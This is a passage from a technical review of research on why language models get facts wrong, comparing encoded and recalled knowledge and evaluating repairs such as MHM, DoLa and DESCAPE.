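Even an instruction to be accurate can cause an error. Mistral-7B had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but with this instruction it answered "Pacific Ocean".

Simhi and colleagues then tried to correct both kinds of error by telling the model to be factual regardless of any issues in the text. The instruction fixed 9–51% of HK+ errors, depending on the model and setting, but only about 1–3% of HK− errors. Part of this difference comes from how they selected the HK+ questions. The model had already answered these correctly under another prompt, so almost any further change gave it a good chance of being right again.

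The HK− label is also less reliable than the HK+ label. Six right answers are good evidence that a model has encoded a fact, but a model that has encoded it may still answer wrongly six times if the right answer is improbable under that prompt. Jiang and colleagues had already found that a model can give the right answer under one wording of a prompt and miss it under another.

### Answers that a model recognises but never gives

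Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, show how much repeated questioning can miss. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones:

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that the model produces an answer or calls it true when asked. For internal scores, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden states as it read a question with a candidate answer. If K is higher with the internal scores than with any external ones, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

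One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Probability of producing it | Internal score |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.065 |
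| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **8/8** |

Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. Across three models, K was on average 40% higher with internal scores than with the best external ones. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

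In 56% of questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list, and the classifier ranked it above every wrong candidate in 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those the model never answered correctly. The figure was 7.2% of all questions under a stricter rule that also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%. Simhi and colleagues' test would label all of these errors HK−.

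Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, though, and a classifier may pick the right one even if the model doesn't hold the fact. If the sampled answers included many improbable names, a real and fairly well-known author could stand out even if the model didn't connect that author with the book. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by using the model's own likely mistakes as the wrong candidates. They could have checked for it further by adding candidates that correctly answer other questions, which would be equally real but wrong. Their method also needs access to hidden states, so it can't be applied to closed models.

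### Encoded facts and known facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model holds a fact without needing its weights, by recreating the context in which the model probably learned the fact. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and used web search to filter out ambiguous ones.

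One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The researchers test it in these ways:

| What it tests | Task |
|---|---|
| Encoding | Continue the Wikipedia text about the band, which stops just before Paterson's name |
| Encoding | Read the same text, then answer a question about who the bassist was |
| Knowledge | Name the bassist, given the band (a direct question, in two wordings) |
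| Knowledge | Name the band, given the bassist (a reverse question, in two wordings) |

Another four tasks turn the knowledge questions into multiple choice.

The model answers each task eight times. A second model marks the answers, and the task's grade is

g = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

The model passes if g is above 0.5. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes either encoding task, and as known if it passes all four knowledge questions. They run the knowledge questions both with and without thinking, where thinking means that the model writes out intermediate text before it answers. They always test encoding without thinking, because a model could otherwise work out an answer it hadn't stored.

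These tests sort facts into five profiles. The researchers tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, including these four:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
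| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, each still failed to recall 11–12%. Of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro didn't know even with thinking, 87% were ones it had encoded but failed to recall.

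In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% as the models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Recall failures rose because the larger models had encoded many more facts that they could fail to recall. The share of encoded facts that the models recalled directly also rose, from about 6% in the 1B model to 24%, 37% and 47% in the 4B, 12B and 27B models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling increases what a model stores but doesn't necessarily improve access to it, though their own figures suggest that access improved too.

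Recall also depends on how popular a fact is. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. The share of encoded facts that it recalled directly fell much further, from 84.6% to 63.3%.

Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for all but one of the 13 models, a pattern known as the reversal curse. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but both reverse questions for only 74%. In the multiple-choice versions, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. This suggests that the models could often recognise the answer when they couldn't produce it, whereas researchers have often taken the reversal curse as a sign that a model stores a fact in one direction only.

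In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't directly recall, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones, and GPT-5's by 19 points for reverse questions and 12 for direct ones.

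### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Answering a question such as who the tenth king of Nepal was requires no calculation or chain of reasoning, so it isn't obvious why thinking would help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why it does, using three models that can answer with thinking on or off. They tested the models on the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA-Verified, which are about obscure facts, and on 1,000 questions sampled from EntityQuestions, which are written from fixed templates.

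When given up to 100 attempts per question, the models answered more questions correctly at least once with thinking on than with it off. This advantage often grew with the number of attempts, so thinking did more than make already likely answers slightly more likely. Thinking helped no more on complex questions than on simple ones, but this comparison is imprecise because only about 10% of the SimpleQA questions were complex.

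Extra computation explains part of the benefit of reasoning. Researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the improvement didn't come just from switching the model into its thinking mode. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers before it answers. But very long filler made the results worse, and filler never helped as much as real reasoning.

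The model also benefits from recalling related facts, which the researchers call factual priming. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong person as Nepal's tenth king. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then removed the fact that revealed the answer and gave the remaining facts from this reasoning to the model with thinking off, and it again answered correctly. When they supplied meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. Lists of facts also worked better than meaningless text across both sets of questions.

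Facts that a model recalls while reasoning can be wrong, and such errors often accompany wrong answers. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of reasoning traces with only correct facts led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of this difference may arise because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question, they found a weaker difference. Some groups had as few as ten traces, so random variation could produce part of the remaining difference.

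### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

Calderon and colleagues deliberately require less evidence for encoding than for knowledge. They take one success as enough to show that a model has encoded a fact, but expect a model that knows the fact to answer correctly across questions. This difference would create a gap between encoding and knowledge even if a model recalled facts equally well in every context. The following calculation, which is not theirs, shows how large the gap could be.

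Suppose that a model has a 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks, and that the results are independent. The chance that it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks is

1 − 0.1² = 0.99

and the chance that it passes all four knowledge questions is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

The researchers would conclude that this model had encoded 99% of the facts but knew only 66%. Those figures are close to GPT-5's 95% and 62%, yet in this example the Wikipedia text made no difference. Other pass rates give:

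| Chance of passing each task | Counted as encoded | Counted as known |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.8% | 81% |
| 90% | 99% | 66% |
| 80% | 96% | 41% |

Real results aren't independent, since a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others. If a model always passed all six tasks or failed all six, the definitions would create no gap. For a model with a 90% pass rate, the definitions could therefore account for anywhere from 0 to 33 points of the gap. Calderon and colleagues report part of the overlap between tasks, which helps narrow this range. Of the facts that the larger models didn't know, they failed both the direct and the reverse questions for only 15–30%, and failed in just one direction for the rest. The share failed in both directions would be about 10% if the tasks were independent with 90% pass rates, and 100% if the tasks always agreed. The reported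 shares are closer to 10%, so the definitions probably explain a good part of the gap.

The popularity result has the same problem. If rare facts lower the chance of passing each task from 95% to 80%, the encoded share falls by 4 points while the known share falls by 40. If rare facts were simply harder in every context, we would therefore expect a small gap in encoding and a large one in recall. The contrast in how often thinking helps also follows partly from how facts are classified, because a fact that already passes an encoding task is probably closer to passing the knowledge questions.

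Two of the researchers' checks address only part of this objection. When they raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, the strongest models still counted as having encoded nearly all the facts, so those models weren't barely passing the encoding tasks. They also compared the two wordings of each question in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. But a model could do equally well on both wordings overall and still fail on different facts with each one.

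A fairer test would compare two single tasks, the direct question and the lightly edited version of it that follows the Wikipedia text. The difference between their pass rates would show how much the text helps, though some of that help could come from clues. The text on Love and Money, for example, gives the band's home city and names its other three founders, which narrows down who the bassist might be, although the researchers tried to choose answers that were hard to guess.

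### Evidence that does not depend on the definitions

Comparing direct and reverse questions avoids this problem, because the model has to answer two questions correctly in each direction. Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern when they included facts the model hadn't encoded. Reverse questions are harder only when the model has to produce the answer itself. This is therefore good evidence of a recall problem, although a model can sometimes get multiple-choice questions right by ruling out the wrong options.

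*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar split after fine-tuning on a specialised subject. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer, fell from 65% to 44%, while scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or improved slightly. The multiple-choice tests cover different facts from TriviaQA, so the result is only suggestive.

The overall effect of thinking is stronger evidence. GPT-5 knew 61.8% of the WikiProfile facts without thinking, and 84.1% counting facts it knew only with thinking. It had to pass the same four questions either way. The second figure is slightly too high because the model sometimes loses a fact when it thinks. Thinking gave the model no outside information, so the additional answers must have come from its weights. It could have inferred some of them from other facts, but few questions about the bassist of a particular band can be answered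 that way. More random variation between attempts doesn't explain the improvement either, because the models trained to think became more consistent as well as more accurate.

Another way to test for a stored fact is to supply the start of the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. Every answer had at least two tokens, so the model always had to supply the rest. This corrected 40–50% of the errors in 13 models, including those with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and a smaller share in the three weakest. A random first token lowered accuracy.

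The cue also gives away part of the answer, so a model could use it to complete a familiar name that it had never linked to the question. Sok and colleagues tested this by comparing right and wrong first tokens that began the same type of answer and to which the model had given about the same probability. The models continued more confidently from the right ones. Most of the errors that the cue corrected also disappeared when the models reasoned without it, which is better evidence that they had encoded the facts.

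Training can also bring out answers that a model seldom gives. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by rewarding right answers, then tested them on facts that weren't in the training. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average, relative to the starting level, even though the training couldn't have taught the models those facts directly.

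Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question before training. Of the questions the model first got wrong, training corrected about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct answers among the 128, and 6–13% of those with none. Some of the improvement may come from learning what kind of answer the questions call for, such as a full date or just a year. But the improvement carried over between most of the datasets, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation. On SimpleQA, where the models scored around 4–5% before training, there was no meaningful improvement. Many of the facts these smaller models get wrong there may be missing from their weights.

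For WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to train on it, and they caution that their findings may not apply to other sources. A model that has encoded 98% of the WikiProfile facts may have encoded a much smaller share of the facts about a small company or a local politician.

### Facts that appear in short answers but not long ones

A model can also get a fact right when asked for it alone but wrong in a longer answer. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested this on 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using 3,000 short questions and 600 long ones, each of which combined five short questions about one topic.

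For 73–78% of the facts, the short and long answers were either both right or both wrong. For most of the rest, the short answer was right and the long one was wrong. Unless the short answer was a lucky guess, the model had encoded those facts, so Obaid ul Islam and colleagues treat these errors as retrieval failures. They treat two wrong answers as a sign of missing knowledge, but that inference is less certain. In one example, the model gave "264 to 243 BCE" in the short answer and "264 to 241 AD" in the long one. Both are wrong, but together they contain every part of the right answer, 264 to 241 BCE.

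In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. The researchers suggest that keeping track of several requests makes retrieval harder. But they generated the questions from Wikipedia articles, and the later questions may have been harder because they concerned more obscure details. Comparing short-answer accuracy for the same five positions would separate these explanations. Accuracy also rose to 57% after four right answers in a row, but this may be because a model that gets four facts right is probably writing about a familiar topic.

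The study also removed components from four small Qwen models, one at a time, and measured how much each mattered for the answer. The short and long answers relied on more of the same components when both were right than when only one was. A classifier using this overlap could tell the two cases apart about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, a right answer and a wrong one usually contain different words, so we would expect them to share fewer components anyway. The overlap doesn't show at which stage the long answer lost the fact.

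### How this relates to the two internal failures

A recall failure in Calderon and colleagues' sense is not the same as an extraction failure. Their tests show whether a fact is in the weights, whereas the difference between enrichment and extraction failures depends on whether the right object was present at the subject for a particular prompt. A wrong answer can therefore fall into any of four groups:

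| | Right object loaded at the subject | Right object not loaded |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact encoded** | An extraction failure | An enrichment failure, even though the model holds the fact |
| **Fact not encoded** | Shouldn't happen, so one of the tests is probably wrong | An enrichment failure because the model never learned the fact |

Both cases in the top row are recall failures. Allen-Zhu and Li's model could recite a person's employer from a biography but not recall it from the name alone, which shows that a model can encode a fact and still fail to recall it. The Wikipedia text in Calderon and colleagues' test may help by supplying the context the model needs to recall a fact it has already encoded.

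An error could appear in the bottom left if the lens ranked the right object highly by chance, or if the encoding tasks missed a fact the model had learned from a source other than Wikipedia.

Many of the leading models' errors could therefore be enrichment failures on facts they have encoded, so the finding that they have encoded nearly all of these facts doesn't show that most of their errors are extraction failures. Yu and colleagues' shares of enrichment failures can also include encoded facts, so they don't measure how much a model has never learned.

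Researchers could measure all four groups in Gemma 3, whose weights are open. They would run the encoding tasks on each fact the model gets wrong, then apply a lens at the subject's name in the direct question. WikiProfile's questions are poorly suited to this because many answers have several tokens and the relation often comes before the subject. Simpler questions about the same facts, with the subject first and a one-word answer, would work better. The lens test would also need the control with swapped subjects.

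## Repairs aimed at each cause

A model needs new information if it lacks a fact, but it should need none if it has loaded the fact and then picked another answer. Recent experiments broadly support this prediction, although they sort errors by the model's behaviour rather than with the logit lens. Yu and colleagues based a repair on the two causes they identified, and it beat most alternatives, but their comparison can't show whether the repair fixed the recall process or taught the model the fact anew.

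### What each failure should respond to

When enrichment fails, a search result in the prompt or further training could supply the missing information. Rewording the question, changing attention or using a different decoding rule (the procedure that turns probabilities into words) might be enough to fix an extraction failure.

Huang (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works. A search result can settle a question about an event unfamiliar to the model. Asking the model the same question repeatedly can reveal that its answers disagree, but it adds no independent evidence.

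Enrichment can also fail for a fact the model has encoded. Extra context or thinking may then help the model recall it, so the strict prediction applies only to facts the model never learned.

| State of the fact | Should help | Shouldn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Search results, further training | Rewording, thinking, new decoding rules |
| Encoded but not loaded at the subject | Context that triggers the fact, thinking, or supplying the fact | Changes confined to the last layers |
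| Loaded but not selected | Rewording, new decoding rules, changes to attention, or supplying the fact | |

Supplying the fact in the prompt should help whatever caused the error. If the prompt states that Orica is based in Australia, the model can copy the answer. So only a repair that adds no information can show that the model already had the fact.

### A loss for both steps

Yu and colleagues call their method Mechanistic Hallucination Mitigation (MHM). It fine-tunes the model on questions it got wrong. Let x be the question, y the first token of the true answer and y′ the model's wrong answer. The method applies the logit lens to the MLP and attention outputs in a chosen range of layers and trains the model to reduce

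L_MHM = − Σ log p_m(y | x) − Σ log [ p_a(y | x) / p_a(y′ | x) ]

Here p_m is the probability the lens assigns to a token when applied to one layer's MLP output, and p_a is the same for attention. Each sum runs over the chosen layers. The MLP sum falls as p_m rises for the true answer, which is meant to repair enrichment. The attention sum falls as p_a rises for the true answer relative to the wrong one, which is meant to repair extraction.

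Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lens gives the true answer 1% in one layer's MLP output. In the attention output, it gives the true answer 2% and the wrong one 10%. That layer adds

−log 0.01 − log (0.02 / 0.10) = 4.6 + 1.6 = 6.2

to the loss. If training raises the MLP figure to 5% and swaps the two attention figures, the layer's contribution falls to 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4.

The full loss also includes the ordinary fine-tuning loss, L_NLL, which measures how improbable the model finds the question followed by its true answer:

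L = L_NLL + λ · L_MHM

The reported results use λ = 1.

Yu and colleagues applied both sums to layers 20 to 25, where they found that MLPs and attention write most of the information about the true answer. This range fits poorly with their own account, which traces enrichment failures to MLPs in the lower layers. Layer 20 is well past the middle of Llama-2's 32 layers, and layer 25 is close to the top of GPT-J's 28. They also don't specify the token position for the MLP sum, and the subject isn't marked in ordinary questions. If they used the last position, the MLP sum strengthens the answer only after the subject has contributed its information.

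### How it compared

They tested the method on Natural Questions and TruthfulQA. Effectiveness is the model's accuracy on GPT-4 paraphrases of the training questions, all of which the model had originally got wrong. Specificity is the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct. There were four alternatives:

- Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same questions and answers without the MHM sums.
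- Prompting puts five example questions with their answers before the test question.
- MEND trains a second network to turn ordinary fine-tuning updates into narrower edits, here in the last three MLPs.
- DoLa leaves the weights alone and changes the decoding rule, by comparing the predictions of later and earlier layers.

Each cell gives effectiveness, then specificity, in percent:

| | Llama-2, Natural Questions | Llama-2, TruthfulQA | Pythia, Natural Questions | Pythia, TruthfulQA | GPT-J, Natural Questions | GPT-J, TruthfulQA |
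|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 27.5 / 91.7 | 36.8 / 97.9 | 22.6 / 98.5 | 28.3 / 92.0 | 13.8 / 74.9 | 30.6 / 96.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 41.8 / 82.3 | 44.1 / 96.5 | 37.9 / 89.9 | 34.7 / 96.7 | 34.4 / 86.0 | 46.0 / 92.3 |
| MEND | 39.8 / 86.9 | 33.7 / 40.5 | 34.3 / 91.8 | 25.4 / 50.4 | 36.7 / 89.2 | 33.3 / 83.7 |
| DoLa | 27.0 / 69.6 | 43.4 / 81.0 | 23.8 / 66.5 | 46.6 / 88.4 | 16.8 / 71.7 | 37.9 / 90.0 |
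| MHM | 47.6 / 95.5 | 48.2 / 95.6 | 46.9 / 92.4 | 45.9 / 93.5 | 43.8 / 89.4 | 49.7 / 95.8 |

MHM was the most effective method in five of the six columns, and DoLa narrowly beat it in the other. MHM corrected 4 to 11 percentage points more of the errors than ordinary fine-tuning did, and usually preserved more of the right answers.

### Repairing recall or teaching the answer?

One of the sample questions is who ordered the Forbidden City to be built, and the answer is Zhu Di. A model that trains on this question and then correctly answers a paraphrase of it has learned the answer. But the test result would be the same whether the model knew about Zhu Di before this training and failed to extract the name, or had never encountered the fact.

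DoLa is a poor comparison because it never received the true answers, so we would expect it to do worse on the same questions. The comparison with five example answers has the same problem, since those examples don't reveal the answers to other questions. Ordinary fine-tuning is the fairest comparison, and MHM's lead over it shows that the extra sums help. But the sums also push the model towards the same right answer in six layers at once, so they may help only by teaching the answer more forcefully. Applying them to randomly chosen layers would test this.

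The comparison also leaves out the unmodified model's accuracy on the paraphrases. Rewording alone can correct some errors, so it may account for part of every effectiveness figure.

Yu and colleagues argue that errors on Natural Questions often come from missing knowledge, which would explain why DoLa helped little there. They argue that errors on TruthfulQA often come from confusing the truth with tempting alternatives, which would explain why MEND did poorly on it. They did not divide these results into enrichment and extraction failures or test the MLP and attention sums separately.

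The table provides some support for this, since DoLa was 16 to 23 points more effective on TruthfulQA than on Natural Questions. But the format probably explains much of the gap, because the model had to write its own answer on Natural Questions, while on TruthfulQA it only had to give the right candidate the highest probability. Prompting also did better on TruthfulQA, by 6 to 17 points. MEND's low specificity there suggests a different problem, which seems to be general damage to the model, since Llama-2 lost about 60% of its correct answers.

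A better experiment would sort the errors with the lens, train with each sum alone, and test on facts left out of that training. If the account is right, training the attention outputs should correct some extraction failures on the left-out facts, but training with either sum should not correct errors about facts the model never learned. Yang and colleagues showed that rewarding right answers can improve recall of facts outside the training data, but they didn't sort errors by cause.

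### Where a fact is and where to change it

It seems natural to find the layer that holds a fact and repair the model there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this idea on 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. They used causal tracing to measure how much each layer's MLPs contributed to each fact. Then they replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method from Meng and colleagues that makes a small change to the second matrix of one MLP. They repeated the edit at nine different layers and scored each one:

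rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new object. An edit that raises it from 10% to 91% scores 0.9.

ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits at layer 6 worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13).

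When almost every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, even though much of the variation was left to explain.

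They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) offers a more detailed explanation. It shows that patching part of a vector can change the output by activating a dormant pathway, one the model wasn't using for that answer, and connects this to ROME-type edits. Hochman and colleagues' finding that most facts have an alternative path through deeper layers fits this explanation.

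Even a very successful repair can therefore be misleading about where the problem was. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful on TruthfulQA by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. They first added a fixed vector to each head's output, and heads picked by a classifier worked much better than random ones. But when they used training to find the best edit, random heads often worked just as well as the classifier's picks, and about as well as fine-tuning across the model. They also tried editing one head at a time, and five of 24 randomly chosen heads were each enough to match that result.

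So MHM's success at layers 20 to 25 doesn't show that those layers caused the errors, and an error corrected by editing attention isn't necessarily an extraction failure. These findings weaken the prediction about information less, because a fact that isn't in the weights has to come from elsewhere, whichever layer is edited.

### Decoding with signals from inside the model

DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, was an early attempt to improve answers without adding facts. At each step, it applies the logit lens to an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has grown since then. Leaving out some details, the score for a plausible word w is

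score(w) = log p_final(w) − log p_early(w)

Take the fictional watchmaker Corvell again, with its head office in Bern and its famous factory in Geneva. The probabilities are invented:

| | Geneva (wrong) | Bern (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 40% | 30% |
| Earlier layer, if Bern is still rising | 20% | 5% |
| Resulting score | 0.69 | 1.79 |
| Earlier layer, if Bern is at its peak | 20% | 45% |
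| Resulting score | 0.69 | −0.41 |

DoLa corrects the error if Geneva is an early guess and Bern emerges in later layers. But Jiang and colleagues found many failures in which the right answer rose in the middle layers before late MLPs pushed it down. If DoLa compares the final layer with one near that peak, it penalises the right answer. As Huang notes, a word's probability can also grow through the layers because the model is becoming more confident in a mistake.

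A newer method, DESCAPE, measures how much each candidate word depends on the MLPs. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, first set the MLP outputs to zero in one group of neighbouring layers at a time, to find the group that matters most for factual answers. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B this was layers 12 to 18, and in Mistral-7B it was layers 20 to 26. The signal for a candidate word v is

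δ(v) = log p(v) − log p_without(v)

where p_without is the word's probability when those MLPs output zero. The signal was near zero for words like "the" and higher for names and numbers. Wrong words more often produced unusually large values, so DESCAPE rewards moderate values and penalises extreme ones:

score(v) = log p(v) − 0.5 · max(0, δ(v) − 3) + 0.3 (if δ(v) is at least 0.5 but below 3)

For example, when asked which Northern European country has had the best results in the PISA school tests since 2015, Llama-3.1 answers "Finland". The benchmark's answer is "Estonia". If "Finland" had a probability of 50% and a signal of 5, it would score −0.69 − 1.0 = −1.69. "Estonia", with 30% and a signal of 2, would score −1.20 + 0.3 = −0.90 and win. (Only the words come from the study.)

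Computing the signal directly would mean running the model twice at every step, so a small trained network estimates it instead. DESCAPE then takes only 10% longer than ordinary decoding, which always picks the most probable word. Each cell gives the scores for ordinary decoding, DoLa and DESCAPE, in that order:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 44.4 / 39.3 / 48.5 | 41.6 / 43.0 / 43.4 | 39.7 / 34.3 / 42.2 |
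| FActScore, accuracy of biographies | 47.1 / 47.3 / 67.2 | 47.0 / 45.6 / 47.9 | 40.7 / 28.6 / 40.8 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 35.7 / 47.3 / 39.8 | 35.2 / 30.7 / 41.2 | 48.1 / 38.2 / 49.6 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 10.1 / 8.9 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0.2 / 0.5 | 11.1 / 7.6 / 8.0 |

DoLa lowered nine of the twelve scores, so it doesn't reliably help these newer models. DESCAPE raised ten, but several of the gains are less impressive than they look. On TruthfulQA, Llama's answers became more informative but slightly less truthful. On TriviaQA, Llama scored 53.6% using only beam search, a standard technique that tracks several candidate answers at once and is part of DESCAPE.

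The 20-point gain on biographies may also come more from DESCAPE's search procedure than from its signal. In a smaller test on 100 biographies, the procedure scored 57.8 with the reward and penalty turned off and 61.6 with them on. Scores on Natural Questions are low partly because long answers fail an exact match. Asking for a short phrase raised these scores by 11 to 13 points.

On TruthfulQA, the directly computed signal did slightly worse than the network's estimate of it in all three models. This is surprising if the signal works for the reason given. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms can penalise correct words, but it is unclear how often DESCAPE penalises well-stored facts, which might depend heavily on the same MLPs.

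DESCAPE considers 12 candidates for each partial answer, so it can't produce a word that the model ranks below them. Its developers say that it mainly targets errors where the model has the knowledge but doesn't distinguish these from errors caused by missing knowledge. They don't report separate results for the two.

### Results for each kind of error

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) report separate results for recoverable and persistent errors in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For every wrong answer, they tried up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings. If any of these produced the right answer, they counted the error as recoverable (a "semantic illusion"). If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they counted it as persistent (a "confabulation").

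They then evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors, giving the methods only the original questions. Methods based on the model's uncertainty corrected an average of 29.5% of the recoverable errors they detected, but only 3.9% of the persistent ones. Only methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of persistent errors, about 20%, and they corrected more of the recoverable ones. The two-cause account predicts this, since supplying a fact should help with both kinds of error.

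The 20% is low for methods meant to supply the missing fact. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often didn't contain the fact.

Some of the difference between the two kinds of error comes from how they were sorted. For a typical recoverable error, Llama already answered correctly on 13% of paraphrases and Gemma on 17%. A method that only produced a fresh answer might correct about that share of recoverable errors, which is roughly half of the 29.5%. An error also counts as recoverable if the model reached the right answer by a lucky guess. A model with a 2% chance of guessing an unknown fact on each of 30 independent attempts would guess right at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%.

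These groups also don't correspond exactly to enrichment and extraction failures. A model would make a persistent error if it had encoded a fact but no paraphrase of the question could bring it out. The researchers also didn't check what information the models had loaded at the subject.

### Restoring access to a learned fact

The clearest evidence that a repair can work without new information comes from small models whose training the researchers controlled. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught Pythia-410M the capitals of fictional countries using only sentences like "The capital of X is Y". The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but it never produced the right answer when the same request was written as a list item, "- Capital of X:".

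They corrected this by replacing only the vector at the last position of the prompt with the corresponding vector from the successful wording. Accuracy on the list item rose from 0% to 96.3%. Using a random vector of the same length had no effect, nor did replacing the vector at the country's name. The replacement might have carried the answer with it, so they also tested vectors from prompts about other countries, which gave 95.1%, and from prompts about currencies, which gave 94.6%. These vectors can't have contained the capital, so the model must have had it already.

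Training can also fix the problem without showing the model any of the test facts in the new format. Jang and colleagues first trained another copy of the model on unrelated capitals written in five formats, then taught it the same new capitals as plain sentences. It answered 97.7% of the list items correctly, though the five formats didn't include lists. Accuracy still reached 63.9% when the first round of training paired every country with the wrong capital. The MHM experiment lacks this kind of control, in which training improves access to facts without supplying them.

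The failure here is simpler than answering "Paris" for Toulouse's twin city, because the model couldn't use a fact in an unfamiliar format, whereas in the Toulouse example a strong association led it away from the right answer. Real training text also presents common facts in many formats. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer and larger model, answered 60.3% of the list items correctly before any repair. Adding one fixed direction to the last vector raised this to 99.3%.

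### Supplying a fact that is missing

Search can provide a fact that the model didn't learn in training, but the model may still search for the wrong thing, rely on an outdated page or miss the relevant passage. Huang recommends distinguishing these problems by giving the model a verified passage, replacing it with a plausible false one, and moving the passage within the prompt. If the model answers correctly from the verified passage, the original search probably caused the error.

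Adding unfamiliar facts by training can disrupt a model's recall of familiar ones. Dang and colleagues tested ending the training with familiar facts, which prevented much of the damage even when those facts made up only 5% of the data and none of them involved the affected attribute.
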